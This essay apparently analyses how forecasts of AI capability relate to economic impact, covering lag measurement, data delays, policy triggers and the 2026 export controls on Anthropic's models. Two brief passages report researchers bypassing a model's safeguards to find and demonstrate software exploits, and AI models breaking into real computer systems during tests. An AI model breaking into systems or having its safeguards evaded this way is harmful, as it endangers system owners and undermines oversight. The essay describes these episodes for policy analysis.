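Anthropic could test the competing explanations by giving its staff the rapid scenario and asking them to forecast growth directly. If they answered about 3.7% for 2025–2029, like the AI experts in the earlier study, much of the 17.1% would be due to the model or to AI more capable than the scenario describes. If they answered 15%, they would disagree with economists about the economy as well as about AI. The reverse test would be to ask economists the five sets of questions from Anthropic's survey. If their answers implied 10% growth in the model, economists who had forecast 3.3% directly would have to explain which part of the model they reject.

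## How the six designs compare and how each states the lag

Of the six cases, the 2026 study of economists connects capability and impact most closely. The same people forecast both, and they gave a separate economic forecast for each level of AI capability. Most questions in the other five cases lack at least one of those features.

| Case | Capability side | Uptake or impact side | Do the same people answer both? | Does a condition link them? | When does each side resolve? |
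|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Dates for HLMI and full automation of labour | Chance of much faster technological progress after HLMI | Different people gave the two dates | Yes, for technological progress | No fixed test or statistic settles either side |
| Metaculus | Tests for general AI | World growth, US employment | Some may, since forecasters choose their questions | For some questions | Capability: when a system passes. Impact: from the early 2030s to 2200 |
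| METR | Time horizons | Time developers take with and without AI | METR measures both | No | Capability: soon after a model's release. Impact: at the end of each trial |
| AI Digest | Benchmark scores | AI companies' revenue | Yes | No | Both at the end of the year |
| LEAP | Benchmarks, mathematics problems | AI-assisted work hours, jobs, health | Yes, apart from changes in the panel | In some later waves | Capability: from the end of 2025. Uptake and impact: mostly 2027 or later |
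| Study of economists | Three levels of capability by 2030 | Growth, employment, wealth, AI-assisted work hours | Yes | Yes | Capability: end of 2030, by expert judgement. Impact: around 2030 and 2050 |

AI Digest's capability and revenue questions resolve on the same day, so its results can't show how long revenue takes to respond to a new capability. METR's trials can't show a lag either, because each one tests the tools of its time instead of following one capability until it has an effect. The other four designs give some information about the lag. Forecasters can state a lag as two dates, a gap between capability and impact levels on one date, a conditional forecast or a number of years.

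### Two dates side by side

Subtracting one median date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the lag. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely.

| Future | Capability arrives | Impact arrives | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2045 | 17 years |
| B | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2032** | **2041** | **2 years** |

The median capability and impact dates are nine years apart, but the median lag is two years. The median capability date comes from future B and the median impact date from future C, and no future has a nine-year lag.

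The two lists of dates don't determine the lag, which also depends on which capability date goes with which impact date. If the impact came in 2041 in future A, 2045 in B and 2034 in C, the median dates would be the same but the median lag would be 13 years. In future C, the impact would come six years before the capability.

Averages avoid this problem. The average dates in the table are 6.7 years apart, which is also the average lag. But an average requires a date for every future, and in some futures the impact may never come.

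Suppose the forecaster adds two equally likely futures, one with the capability arriving in 2030 and the other in 2035, and the impact never follows in either. The median capability date is still 2032, but the median impact date moves to 2045, so subtracting the medians now gives a lag of 13 years. The median lag is 17 years if "never" counts as an endless lag, and two years if the forecaster leaves those futures out. It would be clearer to give both a 60% chance that the impact ever follows and a median lag of two years if it does.

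### A gap in level at one date

Another approach compares what AI could do with what people use it for at the same moment. Anthropic made this comparison for US occupations in 2026. Its measure of *theoretical* exposure uses ratings from a 2023 study of whether a language model could make each task in a job at least twice as fast. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. *Observed* exposure counts the feasible tasks for which people often use Anthropic's model, Claude, at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which AI assists a person gets half.

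In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure 33%, a gap of 61 percentage points. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

Some of the gap comes from the method. If people used Claude to assist with every feasible task but automated none of them, observed exposure would still be only about half of theoretical exposure. Observed exposure also excludes work done with other companies' AI. On the other hand, the feasibility ratings date from early 2023, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

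The ratings are also judgements rather than demonstrations. Authorising drug refills, for example, is rated fully feasible, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, specialised software, the need for human checks or weaknesses in the model could all explain such cases. The ratings still seem a reasonable guide to where people can use AI, since 97% of the tasks Anthropic observed were in categories rated feasible.

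A gap in percentage points doesn't show how long it will take to close, so the 61-point gap could take three years or thirty. The gap can also widen while use grows quickly. For example, if the feasible share of tasks rises from 40% to 90% and the share in use rises from 10% to 33%, use more than triples but the gap grows from 30 points to 57.

There may also be a lag between use and impact. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but it found that workers aged 22–25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation. This result was barely statistically significant, and some of these workers may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education.

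Some productivity forecasts have a gap between capability and use built into them. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out a formula that both Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel use:

productivity gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of value added

Acemoglu's inputs are 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which give a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's are 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which give 6.8%. If Acemoglu used their figure for the share worth automating (50% instead of 23%), his result would rise only to about 1.4%. Disagreement about how much firms will use AI therefore explains only about a twofold difference, while the two estimates differ tenfold. The formula gives a total for the whole decade, so it doesn't show when the gains would arrive.

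### A conditional forecast

A conditional forecast removes uncertainty about whether the capability will arrive. If forecasters answer for more than one date, as the AI researchers did for technological progress after HLMI, they also give a rough distribution of the lag.

A conditional forecast with only one date can't distinguish a late impact from one that never comes. It is also hard to interpret if the capability has only a deadline, as in the study of economists, because the economy could have had months or years to respond.

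Conditional forecasts don't isolate the effect of *using* AI either. Rapid progress in AI would probably come with heavy investment, which affects the economy directly. Federal Reserve staff found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that spending on data centres has surged and that AI-related price rises have been large enough to increase headline inflation. Growth could rise because firms are building data centres, before the AI they run has made anyone more productive.

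Forecasters also can't learn how accurate a conditional forecast was if its condition never comes true. If AI progress by 2030 is slow or moderate, for example, nobody can score the economists' growth forecasts for rapid progress.

### A direct question about years elapsed

Asking how many years will pass between two events makes forecasters imagine both events in the same future, which avoids the error of subtracting one median date from the other. The Metaculus forecast of about four years between AGI and 25% world growth comes from a question of this kind.

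A single number of years doesn't show whether the lag depends on when the capability arrives. In the three-future example, a forecaster would answer "two years", even though the lag is 17 years in the future where the capability arrives earliest. Such a dependence is plausible because, if the capability arrives late, firms may already have spent a decade reorganising around weaker AI.

Another weakness is that the start date may be disputed. If experts disagree by two years about when AGI arrived, an apparent four-year lag could be two years or six. The question also needs a rule for futures in which the impact never comes. Without one, some forecasters will leave those futures out and others will enter the largest number the question allows.

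### Grounds for expecting a long lag

Many arguments for a long lag come from earlier technologies. Some economists in the study by Karger and colleagues wrote that electrification, cars and personal computers were in widespread use for decades before productivity improved. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor changed little by itself. The larger gains came when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

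Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish two ways a technology can affect productivity. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading, then growth returned to normal and output stayed higher. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer-lasting effect because it led to further inventions and new ways of organising work. If AI resembles the light bulb, a question about growth in 2045 could resolve "no" because the boom had already ended.

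These historical cases show that long lags are possible, but the cases are few and involved equipment that each user had to buy and install.

Another reason to expect a long lag is that firms have to invest in training and reorganisation before they benefit. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models this process. In the model, firms divert resources from production, so measured productivity falls at first, then rises as adoption proceeds, a pattern economists call a *productivity J-curve*. The model fits recent US data, in which AI investment has surged while growth in total factor productivity has stayed close to its historical average. But the same data would also fit if AI had little effect on productivity.

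Economists disagree about whether the upward part of the curve has begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered the "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect is still small. Their explanation seems more likely because they also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

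Bottlenecks could delay the impact even if firms adopt AI quickly. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a journal article, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose every product takes ten hours of work, and AI starts doing five hours of that work instantly and for free. If workers spend the time saved on the remaining work, output doubles but then stops rising, however much better AI becomes at its half. If the doubling took 15 years, output would grow by 4.7% a year.

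Jones expects these weak links to slow AI's effects but not prevent them. Citing his paper with Christopher Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (2026), he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

The best direct evidence of a bottleneck comes from software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output and employment did not change to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The study shows a bottleneck within one industry, but not how long firms will take to remove it.

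Management may be a bottleneck too. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, without a similar gain across their companies. These are anecdotes, but Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer a possible explanation in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* They argue that economic transformation depends on how well AI agents work together as well as on their individual skills. If so, measuring the lag from results on a benchmark that tests one agent alone overstates it, because part of that time passes before agents can work together well enough.

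The length of the lag also depends on which impact a forecaster chooses. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. The early evidence that Karger and colleagues cite doesn't fit this well, since the sectors most exposed to AI have trailed other sectors in employment, but their wages have not fallen.

Moll and Imas combine several of these arguments in their September 2026 essay. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", and argue that double-digit growth within 10–15 years would require five things at once:

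- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the goods and services that AI automates
- enough buyers for the extra output, and enough investment to produce it
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value
- automated research that makes technology improve explosively

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. They are probably not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also help with automation elsewhere, so the true figure could be higher. Some of the conditions concern the size of the impact more than its timing, as do some of the economists' reasons. An ageing population, for example, would reduce growth whether AI took two years or twenty to spread.

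Moll has bet $40,000 on his view, on terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). His side wins unless US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The other side staked $60,000 against his side's $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet has no capability question, so a win for Moll wouldn't show whether AI had spread slowly or had stopped improving.

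### Grounds for expecting a short lag

AI reaches most users over the internet, so firms can rent it without installing new machinery, and a developer can give every customer a better model on the same day. This avoids one of the main delays in electrification, though firms still have to reorganise their work. Supply can also be a constraint. Several economists in the study by Karger and colleagues noted that data centres and power plants take years to build.

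The evidence for fast adoption is strong. Carollo and colleagues find that use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast calls the spread of AI "extraordinarily fast" and says the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice. But this is mostly evidence about uptake, where a person who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as a user, as does a firm that has tried AI in one department.

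AI might also help to deploy itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote an argument that automated AI engineers could solve all the remaining obstacles to full automation. Such engineers might connect AI to a firm's old software or design better robots. According to the same passage, however, robotics might take longer, and society could choose to slow the use of AI in medicine and law. The argument remains largely theoretical, and it is stronger for technical obstacles than for legal ones, because AI engineers can't remove a legal requirement for a doctor's signature.

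Some economic models also produce rapid effects. In one by Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The ten-hour example suggests that such growth may not last unless automation keeps spreading. If tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, automating 30% of them for free raises output by at most 43%, a limit that growth of 20% a year would reach in under two years.

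Korinek and colleagues have an "extreme" scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. It assumes that AI can affect half of all tasks and that firms use it in 60% of the cases where it applies. In their "modest" scenario, both figures are 20%. The model shows what a short lag would do to the economy, but it assumes the short lag, so its results aren't evidence that the lag will be short.

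The evidence for both sides is compatible if the lag has two parts. The time from capability to first use appears short, often months. The time from first use to a measurable change in productivity or employment appears longer, but nobody has yet observed its full length for generative AI.

### A model pair

The following questions develop the invented bookkeeping example. The test and the accountancy body that runs it are imaginary, but the employment statistics exist.

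- **Capability question:** *Will any AI system pass the Small Business Accounts Test by 31 December 2028?* Every six months, an independent accountancy body collects a month of unsorted bank records, invoices and receipts from 100 US businesses with fewer than 20 employees. A system passes if it prepares accounts without material errors for at least 90 of them. It may put questions to the business owner but may have no other human help. Two accountants grade each set of accounts without knowing who or what prepared it. The body publishes every score and the cost of each run. If it holds no test in the second half of 2028 and no system has already passed, the question is void.
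- **Impact question:** *Will the average number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks employed in the United States in 2032 be at least 25% below the 2026 average?* The source is the first annual figure that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes from the Current Population Survey, its monthly survey of households. Separate versions ask about 2030 and 2035. If the Bureau redefines the occupation, its own conversion applies, and if it provides none, the question is void.
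- **Conditional link:** *What is the probability that the impact question resolves "yes" if the capability question resolves "yes"? What is it if the capability question resolves "no"?* Forecasters answer both parts for each of the three impact dates.
- **Lag question:** *How many calendar years after the year of the first pass will average employment first be at least 25% below its 2026 average?* The options are "before the year of the pass", "0–2 years", "3–5 years", "6–10 years" and "not within ten years". Forecasters give each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The test continues until 2035, and the lag question is void if no system has passed by then.

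Forecasting on all four closes on 30 June 2027. The capability question resolves by early 2029, and the impact questions resolve early in 2031, 2033 and 2036. The lag question resolves by early 2046.

The conditional answers allow a check for contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 60% chance, and gives the fall in employment by 2032 a 35% chance if a system passes and 15% if none does. The overall chance of the fall must then be 27%:

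(0.60 × 0.35) + (0.40 × 0.15) = 0.27

If the same person answers 40% on the impact question, at least one of the answers is wrong. The 15% covers job losses that don't depend on a system passing the test. The 20-point difference between the conditional answers shows how closely the forecaster connects the test with the job losses, though some of that connection may come from a common cause, such as heavy investment in automation.

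The last option in the lag question covers both very long lags and impacts that never come, because the question has to resolve before anyone could tell them apart. The options also let forecasters express a split forecast, which a single median can't show. For example, someone could give 40% to "0–2 years" and 40% to "not within ten years" if they thought firms would either replace clerks quickly or find that they still needed them.

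## Whether impact questions resolve in time for safety and policy decisions

Governments can wait for economic evidence before making some decisions about AI, such as when to expand retraining, but they usually need to respond to a dangerous capability sooner. In the bookkeeping example, the capability question resolves by early 2029 and the earliest impact question in early 2031. A labour ministry that has already planned its response could accept that delay, but a security agency probably could not.

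### When the statistics arrive

Economic evidence is late because firms take time to turn a capability into an economic effect, and statistical offices then take time to measure and publish it. The first delay probably lasts years for productivity. The publication delay follows a calendar, and the table gives the usual US schedule.

| Statistic | First figure | Routine revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, quarterly | About a month after the quarter ends | One and two months later, then every September |
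| Labour productivity, quarterly | Five or six weeks after the quarter ends | About a month later, then as the data on output and hours change |
| Total factor productivity, annual | Usually the following March | In later annual releases |
| Jobs on company payrolls, monthly | Usually the first Friday of the next month | In each of the next two months, then yearly against tax records |
| Unemployment and labour force participation, monthly | The same day as the payroll figures | Yearly changes to the seasonal adjustment |

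Revisions to economic data can be larger than the effect a forecaster is looking for. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has typically ended up revising its first estimate of a quarter's annualised growth by more than a percentage point, while the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to add only 0.8 points to growth. Averaging over several years reduces the error but lengthens the wait. Employment revisions can also be large. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had 911,000 fewer jobs that March than its monthly reports had shown.

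Official statistics can also be delayed or never published. After the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, the first GDP estimate for the third quarter came out nearly two months late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an unemployment rate for October, because nobody had carried out that month's survey.

Even an instant economic effect would take time to appear in annual data. If a new AI system raised output from 1 January 2027, the first estimate of growth for that year would come out around the end of January 2028, 13 months later. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons, the length of software task AI completes half the time, double every 3.6 months. Over 13 months, that would multiply them by about 12:

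2^(13/3.6) ≈ 12.2

The result depends heavily on which of METR's estimates one uses.

| Estimated doubling time | Growth over 13 months | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 3.8 times | about 100 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, as estimated in January 2026) | 8.1 times | about 220 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 12 times | about 330 hours |

A horizon of 330 hours is about eight working weeks. The trend may not hold, and a horizon 12 times longer doesn't make AI 12 times more useful or more dangerous. Still, on any of these estimates, by the time the growth figure came out, the AI on the market would be considerably more capable than the AI that produced the growth.

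Publishing statistics faster would help little if firms are slow to put AI to use. If they take five years to turn a capability into measurable growth, and the first GDP figure comes out a month later, publishing that figure three weeks sooner shortens the total wait by about 1%.

Small effects are also hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Let *s* be the standard deviation of annual growth without AI and *d* the extra growth from AI. If the years are independent and the normal growth rate is known, the average of *n* years will differ from normal by two standard errors when:

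*n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

If *s* is 1.5 points, an extra 0.8 points of growth takes about 14 years to detect this way, while an extra three points takes one year. Growth statistics could therefore reveal explosive growth fairly quickly, but they would be little help in detecting the modest effects most economists expect. A question with a fixed threshold might resolve much sooner, but its answer would not show whether AI was the cause.

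More detailed data don't always settle the cause either. Karger and colleagues write that labour researchers have struggled because AI spreads faster than they normally collect data. They cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls but no strong link to whether firms had adopted generative AI. A government that waited for agreement about the cause would still be waiting long after the first figures appeared.

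### Which decisions can follow economic effects

Sarma and colleagues argue that different decisions require different evidence. Demonstrated capability should inform security and safety measures, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Evaluators therefore need access to new models before release and enough expertise to test them. For these measures, governments should assume that AI will develop at the faster end of the plausible range. Building testing facilities too early would waste some money, but being unprepared for a dangerous capability could do far more harm.

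Support for research, talent and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts, because these investments take years to produce results and stopping and restarting them is expensive.

Labour and education policy can respond to observed changes in employment, wages and productivity, but only if the government builds the necessary programmes in advance. Funding for higher unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all require years of legislation and administration. A government could use an employment question that resolves in 2031 to decide when to start using these programmes, but by then it would be too late to begin designing them.

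This approach also assumes that disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI suddenly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Waiting for observed effects is therefore safest if the effects are slow, and the government doesn't yet know whether they will be.

One proposal is for decision-makers to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to reconsider any assumption that transformative AI is far off.

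They are more sceptical of automatic *trip wires*, which would commit a government to a particular response. AI has passed professional exams and achieved near-perfect scores on benchmarks that their designers expected to remain hard for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

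Planners may not agree on when AI has reached the software trigger. If METR's latest trend continues, time horizons will grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in under six months. Some planners would then say that AI had reached the trigger, while others would object that it succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time, and only on tasks with answers METR can check.

But the history of ignored milestones can also support trip wires, because without a prior commitment, people may get used to each new capability and keep postponing a response. A compromise would be to commit to a process instead of an outcome. For example, crossing a threshold could require a government to publish a review within 30 days but leave it free to decide what to do.

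Sarma and colleagues also recognise that acting too early can do harm. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and restrict AI tools used for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened, and the possibility of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of precaution. They therefore recommend starting with measures useful on any timeline, such as better evaluation, though they admit that many of these measures would not be ready in time if human-level AI arrived by 2029.

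### Decisions taken on capability evidence in 2026

The leading AI companies already base some safety rules on capability. Sarma and colleagues cite frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that require stronger protections when a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities, even if it has not yet affected the economy.

The US government acted on similar grounds in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable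 way to check users' nationality in real time.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) describes the controls as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. The controls came ten days after an executive order set up a voluntary system for vetting such models before release.

According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official grounds in a letter to Anthropic, which said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true if the letter described the danger but not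 the evidence for it.

Anthropic traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic investigated and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

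Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, which covers only what the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5. It doesn't show that the underlying model was harmless. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and than all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's finding a factual basis, but that there is no precedent for using military-intelligence grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

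In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked for the missing evidence. They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official later told a congressional committee that other government agencies had conducted no review, and that none was required.

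The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress (2026), an advocacy group, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law to authorise it.

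No economic statistic could have informed these decisions. The controls began three days after Fable 5 became available and ended on the last day of the second quarter, about a month before the first estimate of that quarter's GDP was due. The Center for American Progress also points to numerous incidents of "rogue model hacking" in 2026, in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. This harm did not depend on the models being adopted in the economy.

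These events fit Kokotajlo's argument that the most serious risks from AI could come before faster growth. They don't show that the export controls were justified, because the government has not published its technical evidence. A useful question for judging the controls would have been whether Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, could do anything harmful that freely available models could not. Evaluators could have answered much of it within days by giving each model the same tasks. An impact question would not have helped to decide whether the controls were justified.

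### Risk from deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that risk depends largely on how people deploy AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or for fraud. They therefore favour defences outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers, and policies that make society more resilient whichever model an attacker uses. They point out that automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities have helped defenders as well as attackers.

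This is a good argument against treating a test score as a measure of harm. Sarma and colleagues cite the same essay when they accept that both a model's technical ability and the real barriers to an attack matter. For instance, a model might find a flaw in a power station's software, but an attacker would still need access to the network.

But deployment and economic impact require different evidence. A security agency can find out who has access to a model and whether the affected software has been repaired long before AI changes productivity. A single criminal group's secret use of a model is also deployment, but it might never appear in a survey of uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a reason to add information about access and defences to a capability test, but not a reason to wait for GDP data.

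Misleading tests can do harm. In a hypothetical example, five out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 85.5 | 86 |

Only about 32% of the flagged models are dangerous, although the test sounds accurate. Restricting every flagged model is worthwhile only if restricting a dangerous model prevents more than about 2.1 times as much harm as restricting a safe one causes (9.5 ÷ 4.5). A short pause for further tests could easily meet that condition, since it does little harm compared with a major cyberattack. A permanent ban does more harm, so it needs better evidence.

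The June order had downsides, including cutting off people who used the models for defence. The members of Congress noted that businesses and public agencies rely on advanced AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if every company had to withdraw models over a bypass this narrow, new releases would essentially halt.

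### Using forecasts and uptake data early

A forecast can be useful long before its question resolves. Suppose preparing a retraining programme would cost $1 billion, and having it ready during a wave of job losses would save $10 billion. Preparing it is worthwhile on average if the chance of the job losses is above 10%. If one group of experts forecast 20% and another forecast 40%, a government wouldn't need to know which group was right to decide whether to prepare the programme.

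But a forecast of what will happen doesn't show what a government should do about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of an event reveals little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. In the study of economists, Karger and colleagues did ask respondents how each of six policies would affect GDP and labour force participation, both all things considered and assuming rapid AI progress. They also asked which policies respondents supported. Among economists, 71.8% favoured retraining focused on AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee.

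A policy that seems useful in both cases is a good candidate for early action. But support for a policy is not evidence that it works, and most forecasts of policy effects cannot be scored because nobody can observe the same economy with and without the policy. Sarma and colleagues rate economic impact forecasts as low in robustness, partly because it is unclear how AI will spread.

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. They describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating it. People who predict benchmark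 results well two years ahead may not be able to predict employment ten years ahead.

Uptake questions give more direct evidence of what is happening in the economy. The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use every two weeks, so forecasters can see whether use is spreading without waiting for annual productivity data. AI companies could provide more detail. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking how many firms have deployed AI, how many developers actively use it and how often they use it for different tasks.

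Private payroll records can also provide early evidence about jobs. The study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers used data from the payroll company ADP. Such records are detailed and arrive quickly, but one company's clients may not represent the whole economy.

An uptake question is most useful if forecasters have agreed beforehand what its answer would change. For example, they might agree that a rise in AI-assisted work from 10% to 30% of hours should double their forecast of job losses. Without such an agreement, people who expected large effects could treat the rise as confirmation, while sceptics could dismiss it as trivial use, such as writing emails with a chatbot.

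### Conditional trees

Most early indicators are little help in forecasting the outcome that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute developed *conditional trees* to find better ones. An expert starts with a distant outcome and names a possible event a few years away that would greatly change their forecast. The expert then assumes that the event has or hasn't happened and names another that would change the new forecast. This produces a branching set of questions, most of which resolve long before the final outcome.

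To compare the questions, the institute estimates each one's *value of information*, which is high if forecasters expect the answer to change their forecasts a lot on average. A simple version of the measure uses squared changes:

value = *q*(*p*₁ − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)(*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *p* is the current probability of the final outcome, *q* is the probability that the early question resolves "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the final outcome after a "yes" and a "no". The formula gives the expected reduction in the forecast's squared error.

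The forecaster in the bookkeeping example gives a 27% chance to a 25% fall in employment by 2032. The table compares three early questions for this forecaster, using invented probabilities.

| Early question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of the job losses after "yes" | Chance of the job losses after "no" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI pass the accounts test by the end of 2028? | 60% | 35% | 15% | 0.0096 |
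| Will half of accounting firms use AI to prepare accounts in 2030? | 50% | 45% | 9% | 0.0324 |
| Will Congress exempt small firms from keeping accounts by 2030? | 1% | 90% | 26.4% | 0.0040 |

The uptake question is more than three times as informative as the capability question. The exemption would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it has little value. The capability question resolves about two years before the uptake question, so it may be the only useful one for someone who has to make a decision in 2029.

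The institute tested the method on AI risk in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their forecasts of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

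This evidence is promising but limited. The popular questions were a fairly weak comparison because they had not been written to predict extinction. The measure also relies on what eight people said they would believe after seeing an answer. They might change their minds less than they predicted, or change them for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet shown that the method finds early questions that predict AI's economic effects.

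### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids waiting for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If each group expects the other to think carefully, each forecaster's best strategy may be to work out the most accurate answer. This method can produce scores as soon as both groups have answered, whereas intersubjective resolution relies on a panel to judge later what happened.

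In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock tested a method that rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. On questions with answers the researchers could check, these forecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters used the method to estimate how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and reached similar conclusions. Estimates of the effects of AI policies are also hard to check, because most of the outcomes will never be observable.

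Agreement between groups is useful evidence only if they don't share a mistake. In Steinhardt's experiment, both experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress. Two such groups could predict each other's forecasts well and both be wrong.

The method can also discourage people from using private information. An AI company employee who knows about an unreleased model might put the chance of a capability at 70%. But if the employee expects the other group to say 20%, the best-scoring answer is 20%. This is a serious weakness for AI forecasting, because companies often keep their strongest models private.

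### Interest rates as a market signal

Financial markets update every working day, and investors who are wrong lose money. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expectations of transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return.

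A simple version of the theory is:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer having money now, *g* is expected growth in consumption and *δ* is the annual risk of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. The economists found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded that markets in early 2023 were not pricing in transformative AI within about 30 years.

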